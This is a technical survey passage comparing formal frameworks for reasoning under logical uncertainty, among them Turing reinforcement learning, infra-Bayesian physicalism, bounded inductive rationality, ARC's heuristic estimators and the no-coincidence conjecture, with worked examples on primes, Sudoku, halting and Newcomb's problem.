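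In 2019, Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning as a way to handle logical uncertainty in general. The agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time. Starting a program is an action, and the program's output is an observation. The agent knows in advance that a program gives consistent answers, and its hypotheses can describe part of the world as behaving like a certain program. Uncertainty about a calculation then becomes uncertainty about what the computer will display, and an incomplete model can cover both the computer and the outside world.

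Suppose a machine behaves like a program P₁, which is short but takes an hour to run. The agent can learn this from a few observations, because the hypothesis is simple, but an hour is too long to wait when it has to act. A much longer program P₂ gives the same outputs in a second. The agent would need many more observations to learn directly that the machine behaves like P₂, because that hypothesis is complex. Instead, it can compare P₁ and P₂ on its computer in its spare time. Once it has learned that they agree, it can use P₂ to predict the machine's outputs.

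Kosoy would like a theorem showing that an agent can exploit any combination of a mathematical hypothesis and a physical one, given enough runs of the computer for the first and enough observations for the second. At the time, Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details. Regret bounds for incomplete models have been proved, but extending them to uncertain computations is a research programme.

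### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later proposal by Kosoy and Appel, is built on functions that assign an output to every program. Only one such function is correct, but an agent that can't run every program has to treat many of them as possible. A hypothesis is a convex set that represents a joint belief about which function is correct and what physical state the universe is in. The proposal has no separate computer and no fixed boundary between the agent and the world.

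A construction called the bridge transform uses such a hypothesis to determine which computations the universe is running. In a simple example, a program outputs 0 or 1, and the universe consists of one screen. If the hypothesis is that the screen shows the program's output, a 1 on the screen is incompatible with an output of 0, so the universe is running the program. If the hypothesis is that the screen shows 0 whatever the output, the physical state is compatible with both outputs, so the universe need not be running the program.

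The test for whether the universe is running a program depends on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. In Kosoy's example, the answer for "2 + 2" is always yes. With ordinary probability distributions, the construction more or less implies that every program is always running. An agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own program to consider actions it won't take.

The agent's preferences depend on which computations run and what they output, and must obey a monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. For such an agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and an additional world can't be bad, however much suffering it contains. Many people's preferences are not like this. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the framework, and has found no solution that avoids accepting some strange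 philosophical conclusion.

The properties of the bridge transform have been proved, but Kosoy's view that sufficiently advanced minds would reason this way is a conjecture. Unlike optimal estimators, the framework doesn't provide an efficient way to estimate a program's output.

### Whether advanced agents need logic

Demski and Kosoy have debated what an agent gains from beliefs about mathematics. Demski compared logic to prediction. An agent ultimately cares about reward, but it gets more feedback from predicting what it will see, and learning to predict well helps it act well. Reasoning about mathematics and imaginary cases could help in the same way, even before the agent has observed anything relevant. For example, once an agent knows the rules of chess, how well it plays should depend on how long it thinks, even if it has never played a game.

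Kosoy answered that one should first state what advantage an agent is supposed to have, preferably as a regret bound, and then look for algorithms that achieve it. Kosoy knew of natural models in which prediction leads to higher reward, but of none in which logic does. An agent can only run programs for a short time, and Kosoy did not expect proving theorems about longer runs to achieve anything tractable that a simpler approach couldn't. Turing reinforcement learning was meant to capture the chess example without formal logic. Demski replied that people do estimate the probability of unproved sentences, and that logical induction clarified what it means to do this well, even though its algorithm is infeasible. Kosoy agreed that logical induction had helped move the work from purely Bayesian models towards incomplete ones, but did not think the logic was the important part.

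They also disagreed about updating. Demski doubted that every rational change of mind is a response to an observation. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion without being able to name anything they learned. Logical induction allows for this because its only restriction on how prices change is that no efficient trader can exploit them. The infra-Bayesian rule, like Bayes' rule, changes beliefs only when the agent observes an event. Kosoy replied that Turing reinforcement learning removes the difference because the output of programs counts as evidence. The agent's beliefs appear to change without evidence only if one looks just at its beliefs about the physical world. Demski accepted that the change can be described this way, but wanted a general account that didn't require listing the hidden evidence. Demski suggested that a market with separate buying and selling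 prices might combine the two theories, since a gap between the prices resembles the range of probabilities in a credal set, but nobody had worked this out.

Kosoy also asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its prices if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski conceded that this was a weakness, but thought the many attractive properties that follow from the criterion counted in its favour.

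Kosoy has said that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning. Its theorems do concern prices rather than rewards. The obvious way to turn prices into decisions is to price the reward conditional on each action and take the action with the highest price, but no trader ever profits by correcting a wrong price for an action the agent never takes. Occasional random actions would fix this, but the agent would then sometimes choose badly on purpose. As a counterexample to Kosoy's claim, Demski described an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button, at any time, and argued informally that such an agent, using a logical inductor, would eventually press it. Kosoy was interested but asked for a rigorous theorem.

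### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the market idea directly to decisions. Their agent faces a sequence of choices. In round t it picks an option and gives an estimate eₜ of the reward, then receives the actual reward rₜ. The theory assigns no reward to options that the agent didn't choose. A hypothesis also recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is rational, relative to a class of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

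- In the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0, so the agent does not overestimate its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have reason to distrust it. The agent must have followed the hypothesis in some set of test rounds, and over the rounds in which the agent rejects it, the running total of actual minus promised rewards in those tests must fall without limit.

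An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so the agent never stops testing it, but the total paid out per round tends to zero. If the hypotheses take time of order g(t), the agent takes longer by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It can't take the same time as the hypotheses, except in trivial cases.

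Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0, or take a sure payment that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis earns about 0.5 on average when tested, which is enough to meet its promises. The same applies to promises of 0.499 and so on, so the estimates must approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. The agent can't overestimate, so it must earn 0.55 on average, which requires betting on π in nearly all the rounds with the lower payment.

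The theory also covers choices that refer to the agent's own program. For example, option A might pay ½, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew the value of both options would prefer whichever one it wasn't going to choose. The rational agent in this theory learns to take A nearly always, because B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. A maximin agent would also take A, because the worst case for B is 0.

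When two such agents play a game against each other, both earn at least their maximin payoff in the limit. The criterion constrains the outcome little beyond this. For any outcome, or random mixture of outcomes, that gives both players more than their maximin payoff, some pair of rational agents converges arbitrarily close to it. Such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

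These results are theorems, but they describe only the agent's behavior in the limit, and the agent aims only for reward in the current round. An infra-Bayesian agent can plan ahead, and its regret bounds hold after a stated number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with some pseudorandom choices. They leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

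## Heuristic estimators: probabilities computed from arguments

The traders in a logical inductor and the hypotheses in an auction gain influence by doing well in earlier rounds. Mathematicians often make good estimates without such a track record. For example, they can use a few facts about divisibility and how common primes are to estimate how many pairs of primes near a million differ by 2. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, and hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a similar way.

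In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments, and outputs the best guess that those arguments support. Like a proof checker, it is given the arguments and doesn't have to find them. But a proof checker establishes nothing about a statement unless the argument is a complete proof.

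*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the correct total.

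### The presumption of independence

By the prime number theorem, a number x near 10⁶ is prime with probability 1/ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.0724, and so is x + 2. The presumption of independence is the rule that we multiply the probabilities of two events if we know nothing about how they are related. This gives a probability of 0.0724² ≈ 0.0052 that x and x + 2 are both prime.

We can then correct for the relations we do know about:

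- If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 0.0105.
- If x is not divisible by 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and in the first case 3 divides x + 2. So x + 2 avoids divisibility by 3 half the time instead of two thirds of the time. This multiplies the estimate by ¾, giving 0.0079.
- The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, giving 0.0074.

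Together, the corrections for all primes multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which gives 0.0069. We should therefore expect about 69 such pairs, instead of 52, among 10,000 consecutive numbers near a million.

The presumption can fail badly. It also gives a probability of 0.0052 that x and x + 1 are both prime, although one of them is always even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu stress that the probabilities reflect only chance, not the possibility that someone will find a new relation. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the rule predicts about three with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in total. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula. Once we know this and have checked the small cases, the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

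Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, applies the rule to the number of completed Sudoku grids. There are 9!⁹ ways to fill the nine boxes correctly. Each row then has a probability of about 0.0028 of containing every digit once, and so does each column. Treating all eighteen conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹. The main error is that if two of the three rows running through the same boxes are correct, the third must be correct too. All three are correct with probability 1/50,400, not 1 in 44 million. With this correction for both rows and columns, the estimate becomes

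9!⁹ / 50,400⁶ ≈ 6.66 × 10²¹.

### Properties that an estimator should have

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the set of arguments Π. Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose that:

- the estimate of a constant is that constant;
- estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π);
- the estimator respects proofs, so if one of the arguments is a suitable version of a proof that Y ≥ 0, the estimate of Y is never negative;
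- irrelevant arguments, repetition and a change of order make no difference;
- the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates unless an argument relates X to Y.

They knew of no estimator with all these properties, though some of the properties are easy to satisfy. For example, the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound respects proofs, but it is not linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. The midpoint estimate is ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies estimates of how often a logical circuit outputs 1. In that setting, linear programming can achieve both linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change the resulting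 estimates.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the square roots, someone who knows only the first digit should expect their estimate after learning the second to be 90.5, the same as now. A second condition, error orthogonality, is that

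G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. This resembles ♯-optimality, under which no efficient test correlates with an estimator's errors. But ♯-optimality concerns actual averages over random questions, while here the estimator itself judges the correlation. A program could therefore satisfy the first condition artificially by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and treating them as a special case.

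Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried replacing the outer G with an actual average over a distribution of expressions, which turns the conditions into forms of multiaccuracy. They found three difficulties. One is that combining two estimates by linear regression requires their correlation, which is as hard to compute as the number of solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even in a simple problem about products of normal variables. Another is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary.

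The third difficulty is that accuracy on average can conflict with respect for proofs. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row with no two in the same column. Three simple estimates of it use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. The regression that best combines them over random matrices gives the third a negative weight. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the first two estimates are 0 and the third is positive, so the combined estimate is negative, even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by the third avoids negative values for such matrices, but the result is no longer accurate on average. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that average accuracy is the wrong condition, but they had no replacement they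 were satisfied with.

### Covariance propagation

The simplest way to estimate the average output of a circuit is to work through it step by step, treating the inputs to every multiplication as independent. Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs of values vary together. For a product ab, with means μₐ and μ_b, it uses the rules

mean of ab = μₐμ_b + Cov(a, b),

Cov(ab, c) = μₐCov(b, c) + μ_bCov(a, c).

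The first rule is exact. The second is exact if a, b and c are jointly normal, which the method assumes.

Let z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a circuit computes z⁶ by multiplying three copies of w = z².

1. The mean of w is 0 + 1 = 1, and its variance is 2.
2. The mean of w² is 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The covariance of w² and w is 2 + 2 = 4, so the mean of w² × w is 3 + 4 = 7.

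The true mean is 15. The first error comes in step 3, because w is not normally distributed and the true covariance there is 12. Treating all inputs as independent would have given an estimate of 0. If the circuit instead computes z³ and squares it, covariance propagation gives 3. It is easy to prove that the two circuits compute the same quantity, so a linear estimator that respected proofs would give them the same estimate once it had the proof.

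Keeping track of every pair is slow in a large circuit. A faster version takes as its argument a list of pairs to track and sets all other covariances to zero. This can give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and that nobody has calculated Cov(X, Z). Setting it to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2,

although a square is never negative. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would break linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no efficient way to extend this remedy to relations among many variables. Their more general method, cumulant propagation, tracks such relations and has all the properties they proposed except respect for proofs.

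### Deduction-projection estimators

Wu describes covariance propagation as a deduction-projection estimator, a kind of estimator that alternates between two steps. The deduction step calculates exactly how the next operation changes the current distribution. The projection step then replaces the result with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the normal distributions. Without projection, the answer would be exact, but the distributions would soon become too complicated to handle.

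Many neural networks use ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves the others alone. Applying it to a standard normal variable gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The estimator replaces the resulting distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance, which puts a quarter of the probability below zero. A second ReLU should change nothing, but the estimator's mean rises to 0.48 because those negative values become 0.

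Such estimators are useful for rare events. Suppose a network outputs a positive number only when a standard normal input exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Random sampling will in practice never detect this event, but a calculation with the normal distribution gives its probability directly. In Wu's experiments on rare outputs of small language models, methods based on this idea did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which draws inputs more likely to produce the rare output, did better still. Training a small network on a toy task with an estimate of accuracy as the target often gave higher accuracy than training with the standard target.

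Sampling has since become ARC's standard of comparison. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current goal is to develop methods that provably match sampling on neural networks.

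### Deductive and inductive estimates

Wu calls an estimate deductive if it follows from the structure of the quantity itself, and inductive if it generalises from observed cases. Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and someone runs it on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An inductive estimator would put the average output near 1. A deductive estimator with no other arguments changes only the 100 terms it has seen and leaves the rest at ½, for an estimate of

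½ + 50/1,048,576 ≈ 0.50005.

Here the inductive estimate is much more convincing if the inputs were random. But it doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1, as Wu wants a deductive estimate to do. Choosing the 100 inputs with a fixed pseudorandom rule would give an equally inductive estimate, so randomness isn't what distinguishes the two kinds.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call logical induction inductive because it gives more weight to methods that have predicted well. According to Christiano, Neyman and Xu, such a system would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture (that p + 2 is also prime for infinitely many primes p) when first given the argument from independence. It would eventually give weight to such arguments after they had made good predictions. The method that searches for optimal estimators by learning from solved samples is inductive in the same sense.

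### The no-coincidence conjecture

Deductive estimators can be useful only if surprising facts have reasons that an argument can express. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offered a formal version.

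It concerns reversible circuits, which turn different strings of 3n bits into different strings of the same length. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,024 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

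The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program V, given a circuit and an argument π, meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with property P, there is an argument of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such argument.

The conjecture allows V to accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. It has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P, but the only available argument may apply equally well to those that don't. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

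An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC abandoned it partly because V could try a few random inputs instead of using an argument. ARC suspects that the present version, if true, is unprovable in standard set theory, since a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

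We also need a standard for what counts as an outrageous coincidence, and Hilton suggests using the length of the statement. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten of them to be true.

### Misleading arguments

Someone who chooses the arguments can bias the estimate without saying anything false. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, but the estimator has no information about which are which. Its initial estimate of 0 is correct. If someone then gives it an argument with the values of 300 positive terms and no negative ones, the estimate rises to 300. Wu warns that someone may be able to produce any wrong estimate by choosing suitable arguments.

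Christiano, Neyman and Xu reply that even an honest search for arguments sometimes makes an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1, a proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1, but the true sum may be −1. They therefore allow some arguments to make an estimate worse, but ask that a well-supported estimate, such as the one for twin primes, have an argument that keeps it close to its value whatever other arguments anyone adds. They believed that every fully specified estimator at the time would fail this test by accepting spurious arguments.

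A deductive estimator limits the harm from cherry-picked calculations. If someone shows it 300 positive terms from a sum of a million, its estimate of the average rises by only 0.0003, while a person who assumed those terms were typical would expect an average of 1. The estimator has no such protection against a misleading argument about the structure of the whole sum.

Another reply is to charge for the length of an argument, which ARC calls surprise accounting. In a simple version, the score of an argument π for a statement φ is

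log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of the argument. A list of 300 separate calculations then costs far more than a short reason why most of the terms are positive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note that this helps in searching for good arguments but doesn't stop bad ones from fooling the estimator. A critic can also answer the 300 positive terms by calculating 300 negative ones, which brings the estimate back to 0. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe cases in which cherry-picked arguments prevent the estimates from becoming reasonable in any finite time.

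## The guarantees compared on the same problems

A heuristic estimator bases its answer on arguments that someone supplies. The other formalisms have guarantees that compare their estimates or decisions with rivals, tests or true probabilities, but the guarantees use different units. In the table, T is the number of rounds, s is the length in bits of the machine that generates a sequence, ε is the error allowed in a prediction, and δ is the share of rounds in which the error may exceed ε.

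| | Rivals or tests | Questions covered | Measure of error | Rate | Resources needed | Guides action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | Every sentence of a formal language, every day | Gains of a trader with limited losses | No computable bound | Computable, but slower than the traders | No |
| Optimal estimators | Polynomial-time estimators, often with advice | Random draws from a family of distributions | Mean squared error | Excess error within the chosen fall space | Polynomial time, plus advice or solved examples | Only through results on games |
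| Multicalibration | A fixed class of tests | Cases from one distribution, or T rounds online | Bias within each group at each prediction | A fixed tolerance, or order T^(2/3) in total online | Past outcomes and a search through the tests | No |
| Efficient universal prediction | The true probabilities | The next symbol from an efficient machine | Total variation distance | About s/(ε²δ) rounds | Time t^O(1/δ) for a machine that runs t steps, if compressibility is easy to estimate | No |
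| Incomplete models | Every correct model on a list | Sequences that obey at least one model | Distance from forecast to model | None in general; a bound on total error with a reflective oracle | Unlimited computation | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | The best worst-case policy for the true hypothesis | Environments that obey a hypothesis in a known class | Regret | Order √T for some classes | Polynomial time in one special case | Yes |
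| Heuristic estimators | Proposed consistency conditions | Any formally defined quantity, given arguments | None agreed | None | No known estimator meets all the conditions | No |

Published comparisons are scarce. In 2016, MIRI informally contrasted optimal estimators with logical inductors, describing the estimators as more focused on efficiency and tractability. Kosoy and Appel say that earlier constructions for assigning probabilities to sentences are either much further from realistic algorithms or have much weaker properties to justify calling their outputs probabilities. No published theorem appears to connect the criteria for optimal estimators and logical inductors. We can still apply each formalism's theorems to the same problems, and elementary algebra connects traders' gains with squared errors.

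### A hard-core bit

The problem is to predict the hard-core bit of x from f(x) and a random string y. If f is a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output, the constant ½ is an optimal estimator. Multicalibration accepts ½ as well, but it also accepts a predictor that somehow outputs the correct bits.

Logical induction needs a list of such questions that an efficient program can write down, one for each day. The program can't choose x and compute f(x), because a trader could run the same program and see x. If every string is an output of f, the program can write down outputs directly. We then have to assume that the resulting bits are pseudorandom, because one-wayness only covers random inputs, not a particular list.

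The assumption also has to be stronger than security against polynomial-time algorithms, because traders can read the market's prices and the market runs for longer than they do. In an informal summary of their theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues require the sequence to look pseudorandom to all reasoners with the same running time as the inductor. If it does, the price tends to 50 cents. An inductor with enough time to invert f may instead price every bit correctly and still satisfy the criterion.

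The guarantees of Hirahara and Nanashima don't apply, because no efficient predictor can come close to the truth here. A forecaster with incomplete models has unlimited time, so it can learn the correct bits from a model that computes them. Kosoy expects an infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power to treat the bits as random, but there is no general theorem about uncertain computations yet. A heuristic estimator that presumes independence would output ½ until someone gave it an argument containing x.

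### A question that depends only on its size

Suppose the only question of size k is whether the k-th program on some list halts. With one bit of advice for each k, an estimator can answer perfectly, but without advice there is no optimal estimator. According to MIRI, such failures occur because there are several incomparable estimators, here "always yes" and "always no", and no single estimator can improve on all of them at once.

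Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about halting, for any list of programs that an efficient algorithm can write down:

- If every program halts, the price of "program n halts" on day n tends to $1, however long the programs run.
- If the theory proves of each program that it never halts, the price tends to 0.
- If no program halts but the theory can't prove it, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable function f.

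A list that mixes halting and non-halting programs is harder because the theorems on unbiasedness require every sentence to have a proof or a refutation. For some programs that never halt, the sentence "this program halts" has neither.

When the question is instead whether a certain digit of π, too far out to compute in the time available, is even, every such sentence is decidable, and the price tends to 50 cents if the digits look random to efficient strategies. This is true even if the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on that share one answer. A stronger version of the theorem requires the answers to look random only to strategies that spread their bets out enough for old answers to be known before new bets are made.

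Online multicalibration bounds the total bias on these digits if someone announces each answer before the next forecast. Efficient universal prediction covers the digits only if an efficient machine generates the whole sequence, and no machine generates the sequence for the halting question.

### An undecidable sentence

A logical inductor's price for an undecidable sentence, such as the continuum hypothesis, settles strictly between 0 and 1. The criterion doesn't determine where.

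The same holds for infinite lists of axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the theory, the limiting price of the first n axioms together stays above a fixed positive number for every n. This is less obvious, because if each axiom had an independent probability of ½, the first n together would have a probability of 2^(−n), which tends to 0.

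One can therefore price φ conditional on the continuum hypothesis, ψ, by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. The resulting prices are a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. Early on, the ratio can exceed 100%, so the definition caps it there. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200%.

Optimal estimators need a question with a definite answer. For the continuum hypothesis, the closest such question is whether it has a proof of at most k symbols. If set theory is consistent, neither the hypothesis nor its negation has a proof of any length. An estimator that always outputs 0 is therefore perfect on both questions, but its outputs can't serve as probabilities for the hypothesis and its negation because they don't add up to 1.

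Multicalibration, universal prediction and infra-Bayesian learning all rely on outcomes or observations, and this sentence never produces any. A heuristic estimator could output a number based on arguments, as it does for twin primes, but no one could ever check whether the number was good.

### A sequence with half a pattern

In the earlier sequence, the second bit of each pair repeats the first. If an adversary chooses the first bits, Kosoy's forecaster learns the repetition rule, and Kusum's bound limits the total error of a predictor with a reflective oracle.

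Online multicalibration gives a similar result with an efficient algorithm. Suppose one test selects the second bits that follow a 1. These bits are all 1, so forecasts can only be too low, and their errors can't cancel. The bound on total bias therefore limits the total shortfall to order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. If a quarter of the rounds are in this group, the average shortfall is at most about 0.004, ignoring constants.

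The theorems on universal prediction apply to this sequence only if an efficient machine also produces the first bits, for example by tossing coins. Otherwise the predictor may be far from the truth in half the rounds, and the theorems give no guarantee about the other half. An optimal estimator can give the second bits probabilities close to 1, but only on average over sequences from a fixed distribution.

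A logical inductor also learns the rule, provided that the deductive process eventually reveals the bits. The sentences "bit 2n equals bit 2n − 1" are then theorems, and an efficient program can list them. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to $1. The bits must come from some computation, because the definition requires a computable deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an inductor could also learn from a webcam, but leave this for later work.

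Even if the process never reveals any bits, the limiting prices form a sequence predictor. This predictor gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the unnormalised Solomonoff predictor gives it. The bound doesn't show that the limiting predictor learns half a pattern, because the unnormalised predictor also satisfies the bound and can fail to learn one.

### An environment that predicts the agent

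In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an infra-Bayesian agent takes only the opaque box. Infra-Bayesianism is the only one of the seven formalisms whose main guarantees are about the agent's choice.

A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices, but using one to choose between actions raises another problem. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a deterministic agent comparing three actions has to consider what would happen if its program output each of them, although two of these outputs are impossible. Prices conditional on the impossible outputs may well be reasonable before the deductive process rules those outputs out. But the price of an impossible output converges to 0, so there is no guarantee about probabilities conditional on it.

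The theorem on reflective systems lets optimal estimators handle players who predict one another. Optimal estimators give no protection against a predictor that uses much greater computing power to choose the questions, like the friend who has factored the license plates beforehand. Kosoy's forecaster and online multicalibration allow an adversary to react to earlier forecasts, but they produce only forecasts. In Hirahara and Nanashima's setting, the machine generates its sequence without seeing the predictions.

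### Accurate prices that a trader can exploit

A thorough search for the most accurate forecaster may still leave mistakes that a strategy could profit from, even though it seems that one could use any such strategy to correct them.

Suppose that a market prices one sentence a day, and that its price is exactly right except on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On those days the sentence is an easily recognised truth, such as a simple sum, and it costs 50 cents. There are 20 such days among the first 2^20, each with a squared error of 0.25. The mean squared error is

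20 × 0.25 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0000048.

A trader who buys one share on each of those days has gained $10. By day 2^40 the trader has gained $20, while the mean squared error has fallen to about 9 × 10⁻¹². The trader exploits the market because its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are limited. A logical inductor can't have these prices, because its prices for efficiently written theorems must tend to $1.

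Raising the price to $1 on those days corrects the mistakes, but the improvement in mean squared error is also only 0.0000048, and it tends to zero. A criterion that allows vanishing differences in the average may therefore never require the correction. The trader's gains, however, depend on the total error, which keeps growing.

Whether an optimal estimator may make these mistakes depends on the size parameter. If we draw a day at random from the first N, the excess error is (log₂ N)/(4N). If the parameter is N, this excess is not negligible, because it eventually exceeds 1/N², so the estimator is not optimal when only negligible errors are acceptable. If the parameter is the number of binary digits k, then N is 2^k and the excess is k/(4 × 2^k), which is negligible, so the same mistakes are acceptable.

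### Errors on a given date

If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however badly, it is still a logical inductor, so the criterion sets no bound on the error on day 1,000 or day 1,000,000. Optimal estimators have the same weakness, whichever fall space we choose. Every fall space contains a function 2^(−h(K)) that is positive at every size. It also contains every whole-number multiple of that function, since it contains sums of its members. For any errors at finitely many sizes, some multiple is larger, so the definition allows those errors. For example, an estimator could output 0 for every question of up to a million digits and still be optimal.

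In two respects the estimators' guarantee is weaker. First, an estimator can be wrong at every size, as long as the questions it gets wrong are rare enough. Second, the fall space in the existence theorems allows useless estimates at infinitely many levels of computing resources. Consider yes-or-no questions, and suppose that an optimal estimator is changed so that it outputs ½ whenever k is a power of 2. This adds at most ¼ to the excess error at those levels, and the weighted sum grows by at most

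¼ × (1/(2 × 1) + 1/(4 × 2) + 1/(8 × 3) + …) ≈ 0.17,

which is within the limit. So the changed estimator is still optimal, although it gives no information at k = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A market that gave every sentence a price of 50 cents on days 2, 4, 8 and 16 forever would not be a logical inductor.

Other formalisms give bounds for a particular case. A multicalibrated predictor meets its stated tolerance on a fixed set of questions, and the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents hold, up to constants, for a stated number of rounds.

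### From a trader's gains to squared errors

Any rival estimator can be turned into a trader. Let p be the market's price for a sentence, q the rival's estimate and f the truth value. The trader buys q − p shares, or sells if this is negative, and gains (q − p)(f − p). Expanding the squares shows that

(q − p)(f − p) = ½[(p − f)² − (q − f)²] + ½(p − q)².

The gain is therefore half the rival's advantage in squared error plus half the squared difference between the two estimates. If the price is 0.5, the rival's estimate is 0.7 and the sentence is true, the trader buys 0.2 shares and gains 10 cents. The squared error is 0.25 for the price and 0.09 for the rival, so half the advantage is 0.08, and half the squared difference is 0.02.

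This partly converts inexploitability into accuracy. Suppose the rival is efficient, each answer becomes known before the next day's trading, and the rival's total squared error never exceeds the market's by more than some fixed amount. Then the trader's losses are bounded, and since the market is a logical inductor, the trader's gains must be bounded too. By the identity, the market's total squared error never exceeds the rival's by more than a fixed amount, and the squared differences between price and estimate have a finite sum. So the prices converge to the rival's estimates.

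The condition that the rival never falls far behind is essential. Suppose a rival always assigns probability 0.9 to sentences in the blocks that share one answer, while the market assigns 0.5. The corresponding trader loses $200 million on a block of a billion false sentences, then gains $2 billion on the next block if its ten billion sentences are true. At that point the rival has a much lower average error than the market. The market can still satisfy the criterion, because the trader needed ever larger amounts of credit and the rival was only lucky.

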